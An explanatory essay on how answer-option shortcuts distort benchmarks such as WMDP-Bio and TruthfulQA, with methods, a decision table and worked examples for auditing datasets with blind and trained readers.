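A shortcut makes a model look safer than it is on TruthfulQA and more dangerous than it is on WMDP-Bio. A model that has lost the knowledge WMDP-Bio tests can still score well above 25% by following the shortcut, so a successful removal can look like a failure.

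### Guessing the answers in WMDP-Bio

*Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models* (Farrell, Lau and Conmy, 2024) reports that the longest option is right in 42% of WMDP-Bio questions. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports 46%, perhaps because it measured length or handled ties differently. Options like "All of the above" are also usually right. Google's small model gemma-2b-it tended to choose "All of the above" even when Farrell and colleagues listed it first, with no options above it.

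With the questions visible, gemma-2b-it scored 44.0%, about the same as always choosing the longest option. Farrell and colleagues wanted to test unlearning only on facts the model had learned, so they kept the 172 questions it answered correctly in all 24 possible orders of the options. When they hid the questions, the model still got 39 of the 172 right in every order.

That number could be due to chance. If a model chose the same option on each question regardless of the order of the four options, it would be right about a quarter of the time by luck, and 39 is 23% of 172. To know whether the options reveal the answers, we would also need to know how often the model consistently chose a wrong option. Either way, the 39 questions are poorly suited to testing unlearning, since a method could erase the model's knowledge of biology without changing its answers.

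### Three guessers that must all be right

O'Brien and colleagues gave three models the answer options from WMDP-Bio without the questions. Llama 3.3 70B got 54.7% right, Llama 4 Scout 51.4% and OLMo 2 32B 50.1%. They removed the 405 questions (31.8%) that all three models answered correctly and called the remaining 868 the robust subset. Memorisation probably doesn't explain the scores, because Llama 3.3, which scored highest, has a reported knowledge cutoff of December 2023, three months before WMDP's release.

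Luck plays almost no part in this rule. Three independent guessers all pick the right option out of four with probability

(1/4)³ = 1/64 ≈ 1.6%

so luck would remove about 20 of the 1,273 questions. Under B-Clean's rule, which removes a question if any one of three models gets it right, luck would remove 58%. Nearly all of the 405 removals must therefore reflect something that the three models have in common, whether that is biology or a liking for long options.

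The drawback is that a question stays in if any one guesser misses it, so the rule can never remove more questions than the weakest guesser gets right. In the reported scores, Llama 3.3 answered 696 questions correctly. Subtracting the 405 removed questions leaves 291 correct answers among the 868 robust ones, or 33.5%. The same calculation gives 28.7% for Llama 4 Scout and 26.8% for OLMo 2. The best guesser can still answer about a third of the robust questions without seeing them, and a stronger one would probably do better, as GPT-5.6 did on the judges' exam that Ovcharov had filtered with a weaker model.

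### What the removed questions measured

O'Brien and colleagues built the robust subset to evaluate a different approach, which is to filter hazardous knowledge out of the training data. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, one on unfiltered text and others on text with documents removed if they contained at least two terms from a list of specialised biology vocabulary. The "weak" filter was more lenient in the last stage of training, when a classifier could restore flagged documents. The table shows accuracy with the questions visible.

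| Training text | All 1,273 questions | 405 removed questions | 868 robust questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |

(The strong filter's scores on the two parts average 39.3%, slightly below the reported 39.9%.)

The two filtered models score about 15 points above chance on the full benchmark, which suggests that they retain a good deal of knowledge about hazardous biology. However, a program that always chose the longest option would outscore both of them. On the robust questions they score only nine or ten points above chance, so much less of this knowledge appears to have survived filtering. Even that remainder is doubtful, because Llama 3.3 gets about the same score on these questions without seeing the question text. But Llama 3.3 is ten times as large as the filtered models,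 which may be worse at guessing from the answer options alone.

Removing the guessable questions lowered every model's score, but the filters still look about as effective as before. The filtered models keep 54% to 58% of the unfiltered model's advantage over chance on the full benchmark and 49% to 53% on the robust questions.

The most surprising result is in the middle column, where the removed questions seem to depend on biological knowledge about as much as the robust ones do. O'Brien and colleagues take the higher scores there as confirmation that the benchmark contains many exploitable patterns. If those patterns were only cues like length, removing biology from the training text should have made little difference on these questions, but the strong filter lowered accuracy on them by 24 points, compared with 8.5 points on the robust questions. Part of this difference arises because the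 unfiltered model started further above chance on the removed questions. As a share of the model's advantage over chance, the loss is about half in both columns.

The three guessers may have used such knowledge too. In the examples of removed questions that O'Brien and colleagues print, the options are mostly full statements about biology. Someone who knows the field could reject some of them or infer the missing question, as strong readers did on ARC. Any questions the guessers answered this way were valid, and the audit was wrong to remove them from the benchmark.

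Alternatively, the filtered models may have seen fewer multiple-choice questions on science. O'Brien and colleagues checked this by training a filtered and an unfiltered model on nearly 100,000 extra multiple-choice documents. Both gained only about two points on the robust questions, so unfamiliarity with the format is unlikely to explain the difference. Running the filtered and unfiltered models themselves without the questions would test the guessing more directly. If filtering lowered those scores as well, the guesses must have drawn on biology.

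### Taking the options away

O'Brien and colleagues also showed the models only the question and compared the average log probabilities of the answer texts, as in the HellaSwag tests. They first dropped 197 questions that make no sense without visible options, which left 1,076. The filtered models scored at chance on this version.

The robust questions suggest that some hazardous knowledge remains, while the version without options suggests that none does. The robust questions may overestimate this knowledge, because a model that sees all the options can compare them and guess. The version without options may underestimate it, because a model can know a fact and still assign a higher probability to a differently worded falsehood. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) reports a similar difference on WMDP-Bio. Further training restored the accuracy of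 unlearned models more fully when they answered with a letter than when the researchers compared the probabilities of the answer texts.

Another experiment by O'Brien and colleagues favours the guessing explanation. They altered the models' internal activations, optimising the change to produce right answers on 32 other questions. This raised the filtered models' scores on the multiple-choice version but not on the version without options. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the change made the models better at multiple choice in general. If so, the robust questions still contain cues that a model can exploit.

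### Negation in TruthfulQA

TruthfulQA's creators had already repaired it once. Each question in the original multiple-choice version had one right answer and four or five wrong ones, which were often paraphrases of each other. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (Turner and Kurzeja, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% accuracy without seeing the question. In response, *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (Lin, Chua and Evans, 2025) introduced a version with only one wrong answer per question, chosen to match the right one in format and length where possible.

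They also argued that models had not exploited the old flaw much, since nearly all of them scored higher on the new version. That is weak evidence, because guessing scores 50% on the new version and at most 20% on the old one.

The new version has a flaw of its own. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, described each answer in its 790 pairs by six features:

- whether it opens with a negation
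- how many negations it contains
- how much it hedges, with words like "probably"
- its number of words
- the average length of those words
- how varied its vocabulary is

They trained a logistic regression on these features to label single answers as right or wrong, without access to the question or the other answer. It labelled 68.9% correctly, with an AUC of 0.715. The AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance.

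Most of the shortcut comes from negation. A quarter of the right answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the wrong answers. The word "nothing" occurs in 61 right answers and no wrong ones. When Namjoo and colleagues dropped the two negation features, the AUC fell to 0.592.

They acknowledge that a negative answer is often appropriate, since many of the questions are about misconceptions. For example, the correct answer to what happens when you break a mirror is that nothing in particular happens. The pattern is still a problem for a benchmark of truthfulness, because a model that always chose the more sceptical-sounding answer would look truthful without knowing any of the facts.

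The same six features reveal a much cruder shortcut in HaluEval QA, a benchmark for detecting hallucinations (false statements that language models make up). Its hallucinated answers average 11.2 words and its accurate ones 2.3, and the features separate the two with an AUC of 0.973. Another benchmark, HaluBench, copied 10,000 of its 14,900 test items from HaluEval QA, so it has the same flaw.

### How Audit-Prune works

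Namjoo and colleagues then pruned TruthfulQA with an algorithm that they call Audit-Prune:

1. Fit the logistic regression to all the pairs. This gives each feature f a weight β_f.
2. For each pair i, subtract the wrong answer's value of each feature from the right answer's and divide by the feature's standard deviation. Call the result Δz_if, and its average over all pairs Δz̄_f.
3. Give each pair the score b_i = Σ |β_f| · |Δz_if|, adding up only the features for which Δz_if and Δz̄_f have the same sign.
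4. Remove the pair with the highest score, refit everything, and repeat until the cross-validated AUC is at most 0.53.
5. Go back through the removed pairs and restore any whose return keeps the AUC at or below 0.53.

Suppose right answers contain more negations on average. A pair with two negations in the right answer and none in the wrong one then gets a high score and is likely to be removed. If the negations are in the wrong answer instead, they add nothing to the score, so the pair tends to be kept and helps balance the others.

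The algorithm kept 476 of the 790 pairs, including 89 that it had removed and then restored. The AUC fell to 0.528 and the accuracy to 52.2%. Refitting the classifier after every removal was necessary, because when Namjoo and colleagues removed pairs in a fixed order calculated at the start, the AUC never fell below 0.583. One likely reason is that removing too many pairs that lean one way leaves a surplus that lean the other way, which a refitted classifier can exploit just as well.

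Pruning also changed what the benchmark covers. Every category kept at least one pair, but only 22 of the 69 pairs (32%) on superstitions, myths and the paranormal remained, compared with 60% of pairs overall. The true answer in these categories is especially likely to be that nothing happens, and they are good examples of the falsehoods that TruthfulQA was built to test. The pruned set ranked 14 open models similarly to the full set (rank correlation 0.915), but 92% of random subsets of the same size matched the full-set ranking better.

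### Tests with the cues flipped

To test whether the cues can mislead a model, Namjoo and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 write new questions with the style reversed. Each false answer was long and hedged and opened with a negation, while each true answer was a short, plain statement. Checking left 131 pairs.

They used nine language models to turn answers into vectors and trained a linear classifier on each model's vectors, once with all 790 TruthfulQA pairs and once with the 476 cleaned ones. With Llama-3.2-3B, the classifier trained on all the pairs chose the true answer in 26.7% of the flipped pairs, below the 50% expected from guessing. Training on the cleaned pairs raised this to 45.0%. The improvement was statistically significant for five of the nine models. Random sets of 476 pairs brought no such gain for those five, so the smaller training set cannot explain it. On another 131 pairs,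 written without attention to style, cleaning made no significant difference for any of the nine models.

The flipped answers are oddly worded because it is hard to assert a myth in a sentence that opens with "Never" or "Nothing". The odd wording may have lowered all the scores, but it doesn't explain why cleaning raised them.

Pruning therefore made the dataset less misleading to train on, but it didn't remove the cues. The six-feature classifier got every flipped pair wrong, even after training on the cleaned pairs. The cues in the cleaned pairs evidently still lean slightly the same way as before, which is enough to decide the answer when new pairs exaggerate them. Two of the nine language-model classifiers also stayed below 50%. Most people use TruthfulQA to score models, not to train them, and the experiment doesn't show how much a model that has never trained on it relies on these cues.

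### What "clean" means with a six-feature reader

Namjoo and colleagues deliberately chose a weak reader, a classifier that uses six measures of style. These measures cannot represent whether a statement is true, so when the classifier succeeds, it must have found a pattern in the writing.

We learn much less when such a weak reader fails to find a shortcut. Namjoo and colleagues write that a low AUC "does not certify the subset as free of leakage". For example, their six-feature classifier reached an AUC of only 0.591 on SNLI, although word-count models find a large shortcut in the same hypotheses.

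AFLite, which removes the pairs that are easiest to predict from a neural network's representations, left 476 pairs with a six-feature AUC of 0.603, compared with 0.528 for Audit-Prune. But Audit-Prune was designed to lower this AUC. Testing both sets of pairs with a neural reader would better show what a strong model can still exploit.

Neither Namjoo and colleagues nor anyone else appears to have published an audit of the 476 pairs with a stronger reader that doesn't see the question. An audit of the uncleaned pairs nevertheless gives a rough lower bound. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained Qwen3-4B, a language model with four billion parameters, on half of them without the questions. It chose the right answer in 83% of the other half. Suppose that it got every pair right that Audit-Prune later removed,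 and that the test half contained the usual mix of removed and kept pairs. Its accuracy on the kept pairs would then be

(0.83 × 790 − 314) / 476 ≈ 0.72

If the reader made any mistakes on the removed pairs, its accuracy on the kept pairs was even higher. So it can probably answer at least 72% of the kept pairs correctly without seeing the question, while the six-feature classifier is barely better than chance on them.

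The 72% may not all come from a shortcut. Qwen3-4B may know that watermelons don't grow in stomachs, which is the kind of knowledge TruthfulQA is meant to test. An auditor could roughly separate knowledge from shortcuts with the Test-set Stress-Test, by comparing the model's scores before and after training on the cleaned pairs. With 476 pairs, each score would have a standard error of about two percentage points, small enough to detect a large gain.

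GoldenSwag, a subset of HellaSwag that Chizhov and colleagues released after removing faulty questions, is a good reason to run that audit. Prompted models that see only the endings score lower on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag. But when Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on the endings alone, it scored 93% on GoldenSwag and 87% on HellaSwag.

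## How to decide whether a dataset is valid

A dataset can be valid for one claim and invalid for another, so an audit has to start from the ability the builders say they are testing. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) audits science benchmarks for correct answers that models reached by the wrong method. Before calibration, its audit flagged 75.5% of a control set of recall questions, even though those questions are meant to test recall.

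A claim about a dataset is easiest to audit if it names the part of the input that the items should require. For example, an auditor can test the claim "nobody can answer these questions without reading the contract" by hiding the contract. The claim "these questions measure legal understanding" is harder to test, because the builder has not said whether recognising legal wording counts as understanding.

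### The steps of an audit

1. State the ability, and the part of the input that each item should require.
2. Count the labels and calculate the smallest effect that the planned tests could detect.
3. Run a cheap reader, such as a word-count classifier, with each part of the input hidden in turn and then with the evidence swapped.
4. Repeat the tests with stronger readers from several model families, at least one of them as strong as the best model that the benchmark will score. Require an answer to every item.
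5. Run the Test-set Stress-Test, which trains a language model on the items with the evidence hidden.
6. Report the readers and their versions, the prompts, the share of refusals, the random seeds and the number of shuffles (at least 20, as Shao recommends).

The reader model that needs little compute comes early because it finds crude faults before the builder spends time or compute on anything else. The random forest that Brown and colleagues used trains in seconds on an ordinary processor, and the builder can see which features it relied on. Hand-made features can leak the answer, so Brown and colleagues suggest scrambling the labels of the items being scored and checking that none of those items' features change.

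Shao's rule calls for a rerun when ΔEvi is near zero, and the equivalent trigger in a removal test is a score near chance.

Builders seem to skip the trained reader most often, although training one takes little compute. On one H200 GPU, Brown and colleagues needed about 36 minutes for the 5,130 questions of VSI-Bench and 14 minutes for MMMU. The training is worth repeating with other seeds and splits, because their gain on CV-Bench ranged from about 13 to 18 points between runs, although the score on VSI-Bench hardly moved.

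### How small a shortcut the test can detect

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) defines the minimum detectable effect as the smallest difference that an experiment can reliably distinguish from noise. For a removal test with n items and a chance level of c, it is approximately

MDE ≈ 2.8 × √(c(1 − c)/n)

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for a 5% false positive rate, and 0.84, for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. With four options, the smallest shortcut the test can detect is worth 3.8 percentage points on 1,000 items and 12 points on 100 items. A blind score near 25% on a 100-item benchmark is therefore weak evidence that the items are sound.

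Few builders make this calculation. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) notes that researchers in language processing usually accept whatever size the dataset gives a benchmark rather than choosing a size for statistical power. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) uses the phrase "underpowered for its own assertion" for claims that two models perform equally well when the evaluation had too few items to support them. The phrase would also fit many claims that a benchmark has no shortcuts.

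Rare labels also limit swap tests because they leave ΔEvi little room to rise, as happened with the reconstructed HotpotQA. An auditor who tries dozens of possible cues has the opposite problem, since some will appear to work by luck. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) measures how often this happens in its own audits of model failures by shuffling the errors among the items, which destroys any real association, and counting the associations the audit still reports.

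### A decision table

The weak reader in this table is one without pretraining, such as a word-count classifier. The strong reader is a large language model.

| Test | Weak reader | Strong reader | What may be concluded | What to run next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | At chance | At chance | These readers found no shortcut | Train a language model on the items, and state how large a shortcut the test could have missed |
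| Removal | At chance | Above chance | The strong reader uses either a complex pattern or prior knowledge | Compare a reader before and after training on the items; write new items in the same style |
| Removal | Above chance | Above chance | A simple pattern gives away some answers | Find and remove the pattern, then repeat the test in case there are others |
| Removal | Above chance | At chance | A shortcut exists, but the strong reader refused to answer or never learned it | Require an answer; train the strong reader on the items |
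| Swap | Near zero | Near zero | Undecided: the evidence may be unnecessary, the labels skewed or the answers already known | Calculate the largest possible ΔEvi, balance the labels, hide the evidence |
| Swap | Near zero | Clearly positive | The strong reader uses the evidence, and the weak reader raised a false alarm | Run removal tests to find shortcuts in the rest of the item |
| Swap | Clearly positive | Clearly positive | Both readers use the evidence, perhaps superficially | Swap in evidence on the same subject that reverses the answer |
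| Swap | Clearly positive | Near zero | The strong reader probably knows the answers already | Repeat with invented or very recent facts |

### A worked example

Suppose a builder has 1,000 questions about made-up rental contracts. Each item consists of a contract, a question and four options, and each letter is correct 250 times. The builder claims that nobody can answer the questions without reading the contract, and gets these results:

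| Reader | Contract hidden | Right contract | Swapped contract | ΔEvi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-count classifier | 26% | 27% | 26% | 0.01 |
| Large language model, prompted | 33% | 84% | 30% | 0.54 |
| Small language model, prompted | 27% | – | – | – |
| Small language model, trained without contracts | 46% | – | – | – |

With only the word-count classifier, the builder would have wrongly concluded that the options contain no shortcut and that the contracts make no difference. The large model's ΔEvi of 0.54 shows that it uses the contracts. With the contract hidden, it still scores 33%, which is eight points above chance and about twice the detectable effect, so something in the rest of the item helps it answer.

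Training raised the small model's blind score from 27% to 46%, so the items must contain a pattern that a model can learn from other items. The builder inspects them and finds that 300 questions ask for a number. For these, the program that wrote the wrong options always produced one smaller number and two larger ones, so the right answer is always the second smallest. A reader that applied this rule and guessed on the other 700 questions would get 300 + 175 = 475 right, or 47.5%, so the trained model has learned nearly all of the shortcut. The word-count classifier missed it because the rule depends on comparing the options in an item, and the same option, such as "30 days", can be right in one item and wrong in another.

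The builder generates new wrong numbers so that the right one is equally likely to have any rank, and repeats the audit. The large model and the trained small model now both score 27% without the contract, with a 95% confidence interval from 24% to 30%. The builder can now claim that readers like these gain at most about five points from the question and options alone, but not that the dataset has no shortcuts.

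### Why a clean verdict is relative to the readers

If even one reader beats chance without the evidence, that proves that answering without it is possible. Failing to find such a reader doesn't prove that the dataset has no shortcut, because the next reader tested may extract information that the others could not. The exception is a dataset that rules out the shortcut by design, like the balanced chest X-ray questions.

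*DecisionPivot* (Zhuang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit from October 2026 that illustrates the problem. The benchmark tests models that choose from a fixed set of options, for example when deciding whether to approve a request. Its main part has 13 families of 600 computer-generated items each. The reported readers were mostly word-count classifiers and simple rules based on text length, and nearly all scored close to chance.

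In one family, the model must judge whether a call to a software tool is correct, given the user's request and a schema that lists the permitted parameters. A word-count classifier given the whole item scored 52.7%, where guessing gives 50%, but a rule that only checked the call against the schema scored 91.7%. The classifier missed this because a call is wrong only in relation to the schema, and a sum of word weights cannot represent that relation.

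The rule got 50 of the 600 items wrong, and the builders had planted each of the six kinds of fault in exactly 50 items. So five of the kinds are probably visible from the schema, and only one requires the user's request. Whether that is a shortcut depends on what the dataset is meant to test. The items could be a fair test of checking a call against a schema, but they are a poor test of understanding what the user wanted.

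Zhuang and colleagues also score items in groups and give credit only if a model gets every item in the group right. Group scoring defeats some shortcuts. In a family of items about changes to contracts, a reader that ignored the facts of the case got 66.7% of the items right but only 1 of 201 groups. Group scoring would not defeat the schema rule, however. If all 50 of the rule's errors were on faulty calls, each of which is paired with a correct call, the rule would still get 250 of 300 pairs right.

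To their credit, Zhuang and colleagues publish these results and write that they "qualify the shortcut-audit results". They also found and reduced other shortcuts. For example, a simple check of opening hours, seats or equipment exposed 60% of the impossible bookings at the two harder levels, and they cut this to 30% and 15%. The benchmark scores language models with 27 billion parameters, so the obvious next step is to train a language model on the items with one part hidden.

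In *An Exam for Active Observers*, Zhang, Tao and colleagues used a much stronger reader, GPT-5.5, in July 2026. Their benchmark, ActiveVision, has 85 items that require repeated looking, such as following a tangled rope past labelled points. With reasoning set to "none", GPT-5.5 solved 2 of the 85 items without the image and 2 with it. Its best result was 9 of 85, at the highest reasoning setting, while three people averaged 96.1%.

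The blind reader was apparently weaker than the model in the headline result, because it had no reasoning. The control's sample is also too small to show that most of the 9 correct answers depended on the image. The blind reader answered 2 of 85 items correctly, so the true blind rate could be as high as about 8%, or 7 items.

Neither weakness threatens the paper's main conclusion that the models fail, because a shortcut can only raise their scores. The control will matter more once a model scores 60%. Zhang and colleagues expect that the tasks may need tightening as models improve, because the items work only if a short description of the image isn't enough to answer them.

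An experiment with coding agents points to a shortcut that no blind test would find. Claude Fable 5 solved 43 of the 85 items when it could write and run its own image-processing code. A model that works this way still needs the image, but it can replace some of the looking with measurement, so its score is weaker evidence of the ability that the benchmark claims to test.

### When to stop adding readers

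An auditor can stop once one reader without relevant knowledge beats chance in a removal test, because a stronger reader cannot overturn that result. Before reporting a clean verdict, the auditor should try a reader trained on the items and a reader at least as strong as every model on the leaderboard, with the same reasoning setting and tools as those models. If the scores of readers from several model families then differ by less than the test can detect, adding another similar reader is unlikely to change the verdict.

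Beyond that point, a larger model mostly adds knowledge, which makes a high blind score harder to interpret. New items or a longer training run would be a better use of the money.

### Faults in the audit itself

An audit can go wrong in other ways besides the choice of reader. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li and colleagues edited the items of five safety benchmarks, ran two seven-billion-parameter models on them, and recorded the faults in their own software. They sort these faults into five types, each of which has a counterpart in shortcut audits.

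| Fault | What happened | Precaution in a shortcut audit |
|---|---|---|
| The edit never reaches the model | New option labels left every prompt unchanged on two benchmarks | Compare the prompts; be suspicious if ΔEvi is exactly zero in every shuffle |
| The software cannot read the answers | It could read only 44% of one model's answers and counted the rest as wrong | Report the share of readable answers with and without the evidence |
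| The scoring departs from the benchmark's rules | A score of 0.99 looked like near-perfect fairness but meant that the model nearly always preferred the stereotype | Reproduce a published score before starting |
| The error bars ignore pairing | The software resampled original and edited items separately | Compare each item with its own altered version |
| The result has two opposite meanings | No change after swapping demographic groups could mean a broken benchmark or a fair model | Decide beforehand which result would count as a fault |

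The researchers found one of the scoring faults only while repairing another. They therefore ask auditors to publish a history of every fault, including the wrong number readers would have seen and how much the repair changed it.

Li and colleagues also propose six checks:

- The edits reach the prompt, and the software can read at least 95% of the answers.
- The model's ordinary score is at least two standard errors above a trivial baseline.
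- Edits that should not matter still move the score by at least 0.02, because the audit divides by that movement.
- The error bars respect the pairing of items.
- The auditor states whether a good model's answers should change.
- Every repair comes with a test that would catch the old fault.

None of the ten combinations of model and benchmark could have passed all six checks, because the last two were still proposals. That none passed is therefore not evidence against the benchmarks.

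The six checks do little to rule out weak readers. Only the requirement to beat a trivial baseline tests the reader's ability, and the word-count classifier that led to the wrong verdict on SNLI would easily pass it. An auditor therefore needs stronger readers as well as the checks.

### Three separate decisions

Whether to publish a dataset depends on whether the audit supports the builder's claim, so a dataset with shortcuts can still be publishable. SNLI has a large shortcut, but more than half of its items probably still need the premise. The builder of the contract questions can publish the repaired version with its blind scores. Publishing the original would have been hard to justify, because the fault was known and easy to fix.

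Whether to trust an old score depends mainly on the model that produced it. If a newer model succeeds without the evidence, that does not show that the older model could. On HellaSwag, the smallest language model in the comparison with Gopher was almost at chance when given only the endings, so Gopher's 57% on the endings alone is no reason to discount the small model's score on the full task. The best check is to run the old model without the evidence. If it is no longer available, a model of similar size, age and training is a better substitute than the strongest current one.

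A comparison between two models requires blind scores for both. Suppose that model A scores 84% on the repaired contract questions and 27% without the contracts, while a newer model B scores 87% and 41%. If each model either knows an answer or guesses among four options, A knows 2.7% of the answers without the contract and B knows 21.3%. Assume that they also get those items right when they see the contract. Their accuracy on the remaining items is then

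A: (0.84 − 0.027) / (1 − 0.027) ≈ 0.84

B: (0.87 − 0.213) / (1 − 0.213) ≈ 0.83

B's lead disappears. It may have come from greater knowledge of what rental contracts usually contain, which could help a tenant but isn't evidence of better reading. A fairer comparison would use new contracts with unusual terms.

### Deleting items, rewriting them or reporting a blind score

Deleting items works well for isolated faults, such as a few questions whose answers are general knowledge. It works badly when the whole labelling procedure creates the shortcut, as Shao found with synthetic HotpotQA. A builder who deletes many items should compare the result with that of deleting the same number at random. Deletion can also change what the benchmark covers. In the contract example, it would have removed every question about numbers. Brown and colleagues released their pruned VSI-Bench as a separate benchmark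 for this reason, and they conclude that there is no single correct pruned set.

Rewriting is better when the builder understands the pattern and has not yet published the dataset, because there are no old scores to preserve. But it can introduce new faults. Balepur and colleagues audited MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with extra wrong options written by language models. They reported that the share of questions with an option marked wrong that was actually right rose from 10% to 22%, while the share with a shortcut stayed at 12%. One question with a mismarked option asks how an element's atomic number changes. The answer is "zero", but "does not change" is marked wrong.

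Three language models rewrote TruthfulQA questions to correct their writing errors. The share of questions with two or more errors fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but more than half of the rewritten questions contained a new error. A rewritten dataset therefore needs a new audit.

For an established benchmark, the best option is usually to keep the items and report a blind score beside the full score. This preserves old comparisons and requires one extra run per model. The blind score is only meaningful if the models have to answer. Otherwise a developer could lower it by training a model to decline questions when the evidence is missing, without changing how the model answers the full items.

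### Cost and repeated audits

New models are the main reason to repeat an audit, as the later blind scores on MMMU-Pro show. A sensible rule is to repeat the audit whenever the leaderboard includes a model stronger than any reader the audit has used so far.

Auditing a benchmark for shortcuts can take little extra compute, because developers run their models on the full benchmark anyway. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit that reuses those saved answers and adds one run per model without the images. They tried it with three small models on the 1,500 questions of MMStar. On 20.2% of the questions, the models' average accuracy was the same with and without the image.

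Chance accounts for most of that figure. When Degtiarev and colleagues shuffled the blind results among the questions, 17.0% still matched. Only the remaining 3.2 points indicate a real connection between the two runs, and that connection need not come from a shortcut. All three models were wrong both times on 164 of the 303 matching questions, and all three answered correctly without the image on only 26.

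The choice of models mattered here too. Leaving out one of the three raised the share of matching questions to as much as 34.4%, and the excess over coincidence to as much as 7.7 points. Refusals probably contributed, because the software could not read 67.5% of GPT-5 Nano's answers when the model was not given the image, compared with 10.3% when it was. Degtiarev and colleagues therefore advise reporting the range of results across sets of models.

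If builders deleted items after each audit, a benchmark's old and new scores could stop being comparable. Builders can avoid this by keeping the items fixed and updating only the blind scores, and by giving the dataset a new version number when a fault is serious enough to require changes. Earlier comparisons between models may still hold after such changes. When Zhuang and colleagues revised ten of their 13 families, the rankings of 20 model configurations on the two versions had a correlation of 0.986.
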